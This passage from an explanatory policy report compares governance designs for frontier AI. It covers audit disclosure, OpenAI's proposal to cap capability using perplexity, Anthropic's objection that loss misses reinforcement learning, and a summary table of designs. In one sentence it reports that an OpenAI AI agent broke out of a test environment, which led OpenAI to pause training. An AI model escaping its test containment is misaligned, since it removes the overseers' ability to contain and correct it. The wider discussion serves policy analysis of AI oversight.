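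Competition can therefore limit what an audit reveals, though it also provides people who can understand the results. A merged project would have no domestic rival to hide its methods from, but it could cite national security to make the same deletions. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, but the Accord does not require the companies to publish audit results.

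### Limits on how capable AI may become

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities instead of its speed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so the plan is meant for several developers. They would agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the limit only after showing their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

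If every developer obeyed the limit, none could gain a lead by exceeding it. They could still race to reach it, and then race to satisfy the safety requirement first. The second race could be useful because it would reward work on safeguards. But if each company decided for itself when it had met the requirement, the least demanding company would win.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop on its own. In September, it temporarily stopped training and testing its most advanced models after one of its AI agents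 broke out of a test environment. The company says this put it at a disadvantage against competitors.

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

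Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss describes a model only as it stands after pre-training, so it misses the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models kept improving. Kaplan warns that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

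The companies' figures are also hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own private code. An outside evaluator could give every model the same secret test, and Kaplan supports placing evaluators inside the companies. A single project would avoid this problem because it would have only one set of figures, but there would be no other company to question its test or its decision to raise the limit.

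### The designs compared

Only the common rule, full publication and a worldwide monopoly would remove most of the reward for being first. The Accord and the seven safety features are mainly meant to find problems and stop dangerous work, so they could be combined with a limit on speed.

| Design | Incentive it changes | Outside check it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, pause protocols and protected dissent | Leaders need a safety case to continue, and staff risk less by objecting | A board independent of the director | The president appoints the board, and Congress can abolish it |
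| One project trains and tests, many companies sell | The project gains less from an early launch | Companies that know the models well | The companies depend on the project, which can still use its best model first |
| Sale of every model used internally | The project cannot keep its best model to itself | Customers and an outside verifier | It can reward selling a dangerous model too soon |
| International monopoly | Members have no rival to race | Other governments, with votes and shutdown switches | The United States could dominate it or leave |
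| Common limit on speed | No developer gains a lead by hurrying | Rival developers and a regulator | Secret violations pay well, and foreign rivals may not be bound |
| Immediate publication of findings | A discovery gives no developer a lead | Rivals and outside researchers | Foreign rivals benefit too, and companies may hide discoveries |
| White House Accord | Companies have more reason to do safety work | Rivals and external auditors | It is voluntary and leaves the reward for speed intact |
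| OpenAI's proposed limits | Developers must show safeguards before going further | Rival developers | It names no enforcer, and perplexity misses later training |
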